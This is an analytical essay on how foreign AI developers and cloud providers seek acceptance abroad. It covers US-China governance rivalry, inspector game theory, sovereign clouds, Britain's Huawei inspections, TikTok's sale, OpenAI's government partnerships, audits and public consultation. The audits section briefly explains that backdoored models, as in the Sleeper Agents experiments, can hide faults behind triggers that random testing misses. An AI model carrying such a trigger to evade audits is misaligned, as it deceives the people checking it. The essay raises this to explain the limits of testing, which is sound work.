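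Days later, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Xi Jinping launched the organisation, the 29-country grouping that promotes open models, in July 2026. Its members include Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia. Beijing presents its approach as generosity, and the state newspaper China Daily describes AI as a global public good. CNN, however, attributes the open models to American chip controls and a shortage of capital, which pushed Chinese developers towards them as a way to compete.

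The Chinese and American governments also disagree about the United Nations' role in governing AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American AI safety research institute MIRI, quotes a 2023 Chinese statement supporting discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. American officials told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that they rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* describes the two governments as competing for legitimacy. China's stated position is more attractive to countries that want a say in the rules. But China risks little by supporting a UN institution while the United States opposes it, so it has not had to show that it would accept inspections.

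Many middle-income countries deal with both the United States and China. Indonesia joined China's organisation, though trust in ChatGPT had been rising there. Eric Olander, who edits a research project on China and developing countries, told CNN that companies generally prefer several suppliers. He added that developers in poorer countries may find a cheap Chinese model more useful than a slightly better one that needs an expensive subscription and a foreign cloud.

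Buying AI technology from both China and the United States can be awkward. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's model, but soon retracted the remarks about Huawei. Malaysia also relies on American chips for its data centres, which gives Washington some influence over what else Malaysia buys.

A few smaller countries are trying to set their own terms for AI developers. Australia and Singapore were among more than 20 countries that backed a call by Finland and Norway in September 2026 for control of frontier AI models. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that smaller democracies are steadily gaining leverage over AI. A developer can ignore one small market more easily than twenty with the same rules.

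### Inspectors and neutral bodies

Distrust can prevent an agreement, but it can also make countries want inspectors. Suppose two rivals are considering a limit on dangerous AI training. Each gains 10 units if it joins and the other complies, loses 30 if it joins and the other cheats, and gets 0 if it stays out. If inspectors would catch 90% of cheating in time to prevent the loss, the expected loss from a cheating rival falls from 30 units to 3.

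| Chance that the rival complies | Value of agreement without inspectors | Value with inspectors | Gain from having inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.0 | 9.35 | 1.35 |
| 50% | -10.0 (stay out) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | -26.0 (stay out) | -1.7 (stay out) | 0 |

A country that is fairly confident in its rival will sign anyway, so inspectors add little. They matter most when its confidence is 50%, because they turn a bad agreement into a good one. At 10%, even good inspectors can't make the agreement worthwhile. The example leaves out deterrence, which would make inspectors more valuable, and the risk that they would steal secrets, which would make them less valuable. Countries that fear theft have a reason to want inspectors from a neutral body.

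Rivals can agree on general principles without inspectors. The United States and China were among the thirty countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, MIRI notes, but the declaration set no limits that a country could violate. CNN reports that Trump and Xi's summit in September 2026 produced little beyond a formal dialogue on AI and a communication channel.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the clearest attempt at a neutral body. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or affiliation. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The demand for neutrality evidently came much more from third countries than from the United States, which doubted that a UN body would be neutral or should have this role. The panel can assess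 evidence about AI's risks but has no power to enter a data centre, so it can help countries that disagree about facts more than countries that suspect each other of cheating.

The network of national AI safety institutes has more technical ability but a narrower membership. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have tested models together, including in languages other than English. Australia's institute could use the network to help check OpenAI's claims by comparing results with other institutes that have tested the same model. China would have little reason to accept the network's findings about a Chinese model, because it was not a founding member and the American member, CAISI, has a mission that includes advancing American leadership in AI.

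## What makes a foreign developer acceptable

Neutral inspectors for AI barely exist, so foreign companies mostly try to win acceptance one country at a time. They store data locally, let outsiders examine their products, sell part of the business, sign agreements with governments or ask the public how a model should behave.

Some of these measures give assurance about a company's conduct. The company could still do harm, but it promises not to or lets someone monitor what it does. Other measures remove its power to do harm, for example by encrypting a customer's data with a key that only the customer holds.

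Suppose a health ministry estimates a 1% chance each year that its supplier's home government will demand patients' records. The supplier has promised to fight such demands in court and would defeat half of them, so the yearly risk of disclosure is 0.5%. If relations between the two countries collapse and the chance of a demand rises to 40%, the same promise leaves a risk of 20%. If the supplier has no readable copy of the records, the risk of disclosure through such a demand stays near zero in both cases. Assurances like the supplier's promise are therefore worth most to countries that already trust the home government. Removing the supplier's ability to disclose the data also protects countries that don't, though it usually costs more.

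### Local storage and sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service with extra controls meant to keep data and operations under the authority of the customer or the customer's country. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds. An American company can run the cloud with added controls, a local partner can run it using American technology, or the customer can run it disconnected from the American company's network.

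Microsoft's European commitments, first announced in April 2025, are mostly of the first kind. Microsoft stores and processes European customers' data in Europe, and only European nationals sit on the board that oversees its European business. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), a progress report by two Microsoft executives, adds that its contracts with European governments and the European Commission now require it to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, from October, a European partner will oversee Microsoft engineers' remote logins and customers will be able to keep the master key to their data on their own hardware.

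The usual objection is that the parent company must still obey American law. heise's *Not sovereign* reports that Microsoft France's general counsel told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that European data would never reach the American government. In May 2026, a National Assembly inquiry chaired by Philippe Latombe, who had challenged the EU-US data framework, questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon under oath. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), members repeatedly asked whether Microsoft would have to hand over data if it lost every appeal, and Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, never answered yes or no. Google's representative said that the company obeys judges in every country where it operates.

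De Bilbao also said that Microsoft had never given foreign authorities a French public-sector customer's data, and had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. If that record is complete, the risk to an ordinary business is small. But Latombe doubted that companies could publish exact counts when some demands are secret. Google's representative said that American law bars the company from detailing demands under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so it publishes only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

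Customer-held encryption keys are a better safeguard because they remove the company's access to stored data. They give less complete protection for AI, because a ministry that holds the key to its archive may still expose each prompt while the server processes it. Confidential computing can reduce this exposure by processing data in a protected part of the hardware, so the ministry should ask whether the service uses it for the model as well as for storage.

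Partner-run clouds go further by having a local company run the service on the foreign developer's technology. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Google has an observer's seat with no vote or veto. In December 2025, after five years of work, S3NS qualified under SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's strictest cloud standard. An American court can give orders to Google, but Google doesn't run the service. A long dispute could still cut S3NS off from Google's new technology and leave it with ageing software. For a ministry in Senegal, S3NS would also be a foreign supplier, controlled by a company whose largest shareholder is the French state.

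Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud employs only staff in the EU and is separate from Amazon's other systems, but Amazon still owns it. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this arrangement gives less protection from American legal demands than ownership by a partner does.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law with four levels of cloud sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) says no American provider could legally meet the standards because of the CLOUD Act. Even if that is true of clouds that American companies run, it wouldn't necessarily be true of a French company that uses American technology.

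A disconnected cloud takes the most power away from the foreign developer. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's Foundry Local, due for general release in November, can run AI models fully offline on a customer's hardware. Such a system has similar protection and drawbacks to a locally run open-weight model. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of these systems really are.

France's national health data platform shows how a buyer can lose the chance to choose a safer arrangement. The government put the platform on Microsoft's cloud because, the health ministry said, only Microsoft met all its requirements. The Senate's 2025 inquiry report, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, says a French alternative also seemed secure enough, but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to host the platform for two years, but was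 still hosting it six years after the launch. The senators called the choice a clear error because it exposed the platform to American law, but they did not report a leak. A tested plan for moving the data elsewhere might have been more useful to France than another promise from Microsoft.

### Inspecting Huawei's equipment

Britain tried outside inspection with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. A centre in Banbury examined the equipment and software that Huawei supplied to British networks. Capacity Media reports that Huawei paid for the centre but that independent security experts staffed it. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired a board that oversaw its work.

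The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that Huawei's risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board could give "only limited assurance". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, explains that the oversight had worked properly and exposed problems.

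In 2019 the board described the problems as a matter of "basic engineering competence and cybersecurity hygiene", and British officials did not blame Chinese state interference, according to the South China Morning Post. The inspectors had therefore found evidence of poor engineering at Huawei but not of bad intent. That was only partly reassuring, because the Chinese government or anyone else could exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

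The 2020 report found little improvement but still considered the risks manageable, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* adds that Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern.

Britain excluded Huawei from its 5G networks despite having inspected the company's equipment for years. In January 2020 the government planned to allow Huawei a limited role. That May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to use different components, and was no longer confident that it could manage the risks of future equipment. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end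 of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. American pressure and opposition in Parliament also made the earlier policy hard to keep, but the stated reason was a change in the product, which past inspections couldn't provide assurance about.

The Banbury inspectors struggled to confirm that the source code they had reviewed matched the software running in British networks. AI inspectors would have this problem more often, since developers can change a hosted model in an afternoon. A customer who installs a model can compare its digital fingerprint with that of the tested file, but someone using a hosted service can't see the file. Models are also harder to inspect than source code, because expert engineers can read code line by line, while inspectors mostly have to discover the effects of a model's billions of parameters by testing.

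### TikTok's new owners

TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, first tried to reassure the United States with a proposal called Project Texas. ByteDance would have stored Americans' data in the country with the American company Oracle, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. American officials were not satisfied, and the 2024 law required ByteDance to sell or face a ban. Fortune (2026) reports that the joint venture that took over in January 2026 largely follows Project Texas, with ownership the key difference.

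Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX together own 45% of the venture, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) reports that ByteDance remains the largest single shareholder. The venture handles data security and content moderation, while TikTok's existing American companies keep advertising and online shopping.

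The change of ownership addresses the worry about spying fairly well, provided ByteDance can no longer access the data, but it does less to prevent a slanted feed. Built In reports that President Trump's order called for the venture to copy TikTok's recommendation algorithm and retrain it on American users' data. But Trivium China found it unclear who owned the algorithm, and according to Asia Tech Review's *TikTok US deal looks like a major win for ByteDance*, the Chinese side keeps the source code. Retraining changes what the algorithm has learned from users but not necessarily the code ByteDance wrote. If ByteDance also supplies updates, the new owners will have to check each one. Those updates could create a legal problem too, because the 2024 law bars cooperation with ByteDance over operating the algorithm.

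Selling a company also gives power to the buyer. With Oracle holding the data, an American may feel safer if they worry about the Chinese government, but less safe if they worry more about their own. Few other countries could force such a sale. ByteDance had a huge American business to lose, but a developer facing the same demand from a small country might leave instead.

### OpenAI's agreements with governments

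OpenAI has tried to gain acceptance by making governments its partners. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, under which a government helps pay for data centres and its citizens get a localised ChatGPT, with a focus on health and education. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI works with the US government to decide where it can deploy its technology. Partner countries also commit to investing in OpenAI's American data centres, according to an OpenAI security document.

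Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 of these projects by June 2026. About half involved data centres under OpenAI's Stargate programme, and six were only about education. The number is evidence that governments find the offer useful, which is pragmatic legitimacy, but it is not evidence that their citizens trust the company.

A partnership can make OpenAI's products more suitable for a country, because OpenAI adapts them to local languages and services. Local data centres may also make it easier to comply with data protection rules. But the partner can't independently inspect or retrain the underlying models, and because of the US government's role, the agreement does little to ease fears that access could be cut off for political reasons. A partner might get a warning or a chance to negotiate that an ordinary customer wouldn't, but it still wouldn't control the decision.

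The first partner in OpenAI's programme was the United Arab Emirates. *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in the United States. OpenAI promotes the programme as a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI, but the American organisation Freedom House rates the UAE "not free". Residents who fear their own government may find a foreign service less acceptable once that government is a partner in it.

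Britain's partnership failed without any foreign government intervening. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* said the company would "explore" using up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI has since chosen to shelve the project, and because it had promised only to explore using the chips, Britain had little to enforce.

### Audits and incident reports

An independent audit checks a company's systems or records against a stated standard. An auditor could, for example, check Microsoft's new log of engineers' access. Each entry in such a log typically has a code that depends on the entries before it, so altering an old entry makes the later codes wrong. An auditor can therefore detect changes to the log, but not a login that the system never recorded.

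Auditing a model's behaviour mostly means sampling its answers. If a model gives a seriously slanted answer in one of every 1,000 conversations, an auditor who tests 1,000 random conversations has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Testing 3,000 raises the chance to 95%. But if the fault appears only in response to a particular trigger, as with the security holes in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, millions of tests without the trigger would find nothing. Local auditors may think of triggers that a developer wouldn't, which is a good reason for host countries to do some of their own testing.

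Auditors can also have an incentive to be lenient, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that writes a harsh report. The Ernst & Young audit of the Huawei centre partly addressed this problem by checking whether the inspectors were independent of Huawei, which paid for them.

Incident reporting rules give a company a deadline to tell the authorities what went wrong, so that they can limit the damage, warn others and consider penalties. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach. A binding deadline would have made that delay an offence, but Australia would still have relied on OpenAI to find and disclose the incident. Regulators can reduce that dependence by demanding access to logs and protecting employees who report concealment.

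Reporting can make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. If one developer reports ten incidents and another reports none, the second may be safer, may have fewer users or may not be looking for incidents. Users who judge developers by the number of reports would favor companies that don't report, so regulators need to check companies that report nothing as well as those that report a lot. Reporting also doesn't compensate anyone who is harmed. To get compensation, patients whose records leak need a law that makes someone liable and a court that can enforce it.

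### Public input into how a model behaves

Companies can also ask people what a model should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers turned widely supported statements into a "constitution", a written set of principles, and trained a model on it. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did about as well at language and mathematics.

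The experiment showed that public input could change a model without making it less capable. But all the participants were American, so it didn't address the worry of people abroad that American values shaped the model.

Later work has included more countries. In the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, people answer questions about AI online. A pilot had 1,200 participants in 68 countries and used eight languages. One Moroccan participant wanted companies to stop implanting beliefs that serve their own interests, according to the organization. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025) covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In a separate project in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India read balanced material about AI, questioned experts and discussed the issues in small groups, according to Stanford FSI.

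These samples can reveal broad differences but are too small to represent most individual countries. If 1,000 participants were distributed in proportion to the world's population, a country of 20 million people would have two or three of them. A ministry there would have to run its own consultation to learn how an assistant should handle a teenager's request for contraception.

A bigger weakness is that developers don't have to follow the results. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, describes using people's answers as a standard for testing models. Such tests can show where a model departs from public opinion, but the developer decides whether to change it. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about the rules for its models, then adopted some proposed changes, deferred some and set others aside, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. *Democracy and AI*, the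 Collective Intelligence Project's review of its 2025 work, acknowledges that "usable leverage remains limited" in the oversight of AI.

Developers shouldn't adopt every popular proposal, since a majority may want a model to insult a minority. But they could commit in advance to answering each proposal publicly and explaining any rejections. Local groups could then hold them to that commitment.

### Users, regulators and security agencies

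A company can satisfy one of these groups without satisfying the others. While American officials were trying to force TikTok's sale, young people kept using it. Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture* reports that 67% of online Americans aged 12 to 17 use it weekly. DeepSeek, by contrast, satisfied South Korea's privacy regulator but attracted few users there.

Users mostly notice whether a product is useful, privacy regulators check whether the developer follows the law, and security agencies consider what a hostile government could do with the developer's access.

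Individual users and security agencies also look at risk on different scales. A person can easily ignore a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that a foreign agency will read their messages. Among 20 million users, that means 200 people a year, and a security agency will worry that those people include ministers and weapons engineers.

Acceptance can still spread from one group to another, for example when a government contract reassures private firms. But a developer that wants to serve both the public and a defence ministry will probably need two arrangements, such as an ordinary app for the public and an offline installation for the ministry.

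### Trust without trustworthiness

Critics say many of these measures make a company look safer without making it safer. Meinhardt and colleagues report that some call this "sovereignty washing". *The Domestic AI Advantage* found that consumers' preference for a domestic AI weakened when a foreign one showed signs of local effort, though localising a product needn't change who controls it.

Some of Microsoft's work in Europe fits this criticism. It has opened "sovereignty and resilience studios" in Munich, Brussels and Amsterdam and is helping to create a digital replica of Notre-Dame. These projects may be worthwhile, but they don't affect what an American court can order the company to do. Even the all-European board offers limited protection, because the American parent still owns the business.

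A binding commitment that outsiders can check is different from public relations. A buyer can ask what the company would lose by breaking its promise and who would find out. Microsoft's promise to contest suspension orders does reasonably well on both counts, since governments can enforce it through their contracts and would notice if their cloud service stopped. A promise to resist secret demands for data is harder to check because the customer may never learn that a demand existed.

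Britain's inspection of Huawei is good evidence for this reply. The inspectors were independent enough to publish findings that made officials less confident in the company, which a publicity campaign would probably not have done. A measure that could never produce bad news about the company provides little information when the news is good.

A binding contract can still commit a company to something of little use. Checks also require people with the right skills and enough time, whom a small health ministry may not have. The ministry could share inspectors with neighbouring countries, or choose an arrangement that gives the supplier less power and so needs less checking.

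There is also little evidence that these measures change what ordinary people think. In the email app experiment, a server in people's own jurisdiction made them only slightly more willing to use the app. Most of the measures are for governments and large firms, and few chatbot users will learn who holds the encryption keys.

The table compares the measures with the health ministry's five worries. It assumes that the company carries out each measure properly.

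| Measure | Spying | Cut-off | Slanted answers | Poor local fit | No redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage in a cloud the foreign company runs | Some assurance, but the parent must obey its home country's law | Some assurance if the company must contest orders in court | No effect | No effect | Some help if local courts can enforce the contract |
| Encryption keys held by the customer | Removes access to stored data; prompts need separate protection | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
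| Cloud run by a local partner | Removes most of the foreign company's access | Service can continue, but updates may stop | No effect | Little effect | Gives customers a local company to sue |
| Offline installation | Removes remote access | Removes the off switch, but updates may stop | Prevents later changes, but keeps any existing slant | Customer may be able to adapt the model | Little effect |
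| Outside inspection | Can find security flaws, but may miss intentions | No effect | Can find slant that inspectors test for | Can reveal errors | Can provide evidence for a claim |
| Sale to new owners | Removes the old owner's access if data links end | Moves the off switch to the new owners | Depends on who controls the algorithm | Little effect | Helps if the new company is local |
| Partnership with the government | Local storage may help; legal exposure remains | Some assurance, but the home government keeps its influence | Little effect | Can adapt language and services | Depends on what the agreement makes enforceable |
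| Independent audits and incident reports | Some assurance about recorded access | No effect | Some assurance about what auditors test | Can reveal errors | Reveal harm, but compensation needs a liability law |
| Public input into the model's behaviour | No effect | No effect | Can reduce slant if the developer acts on it | Can improve fit if enough local people take part | No effect |
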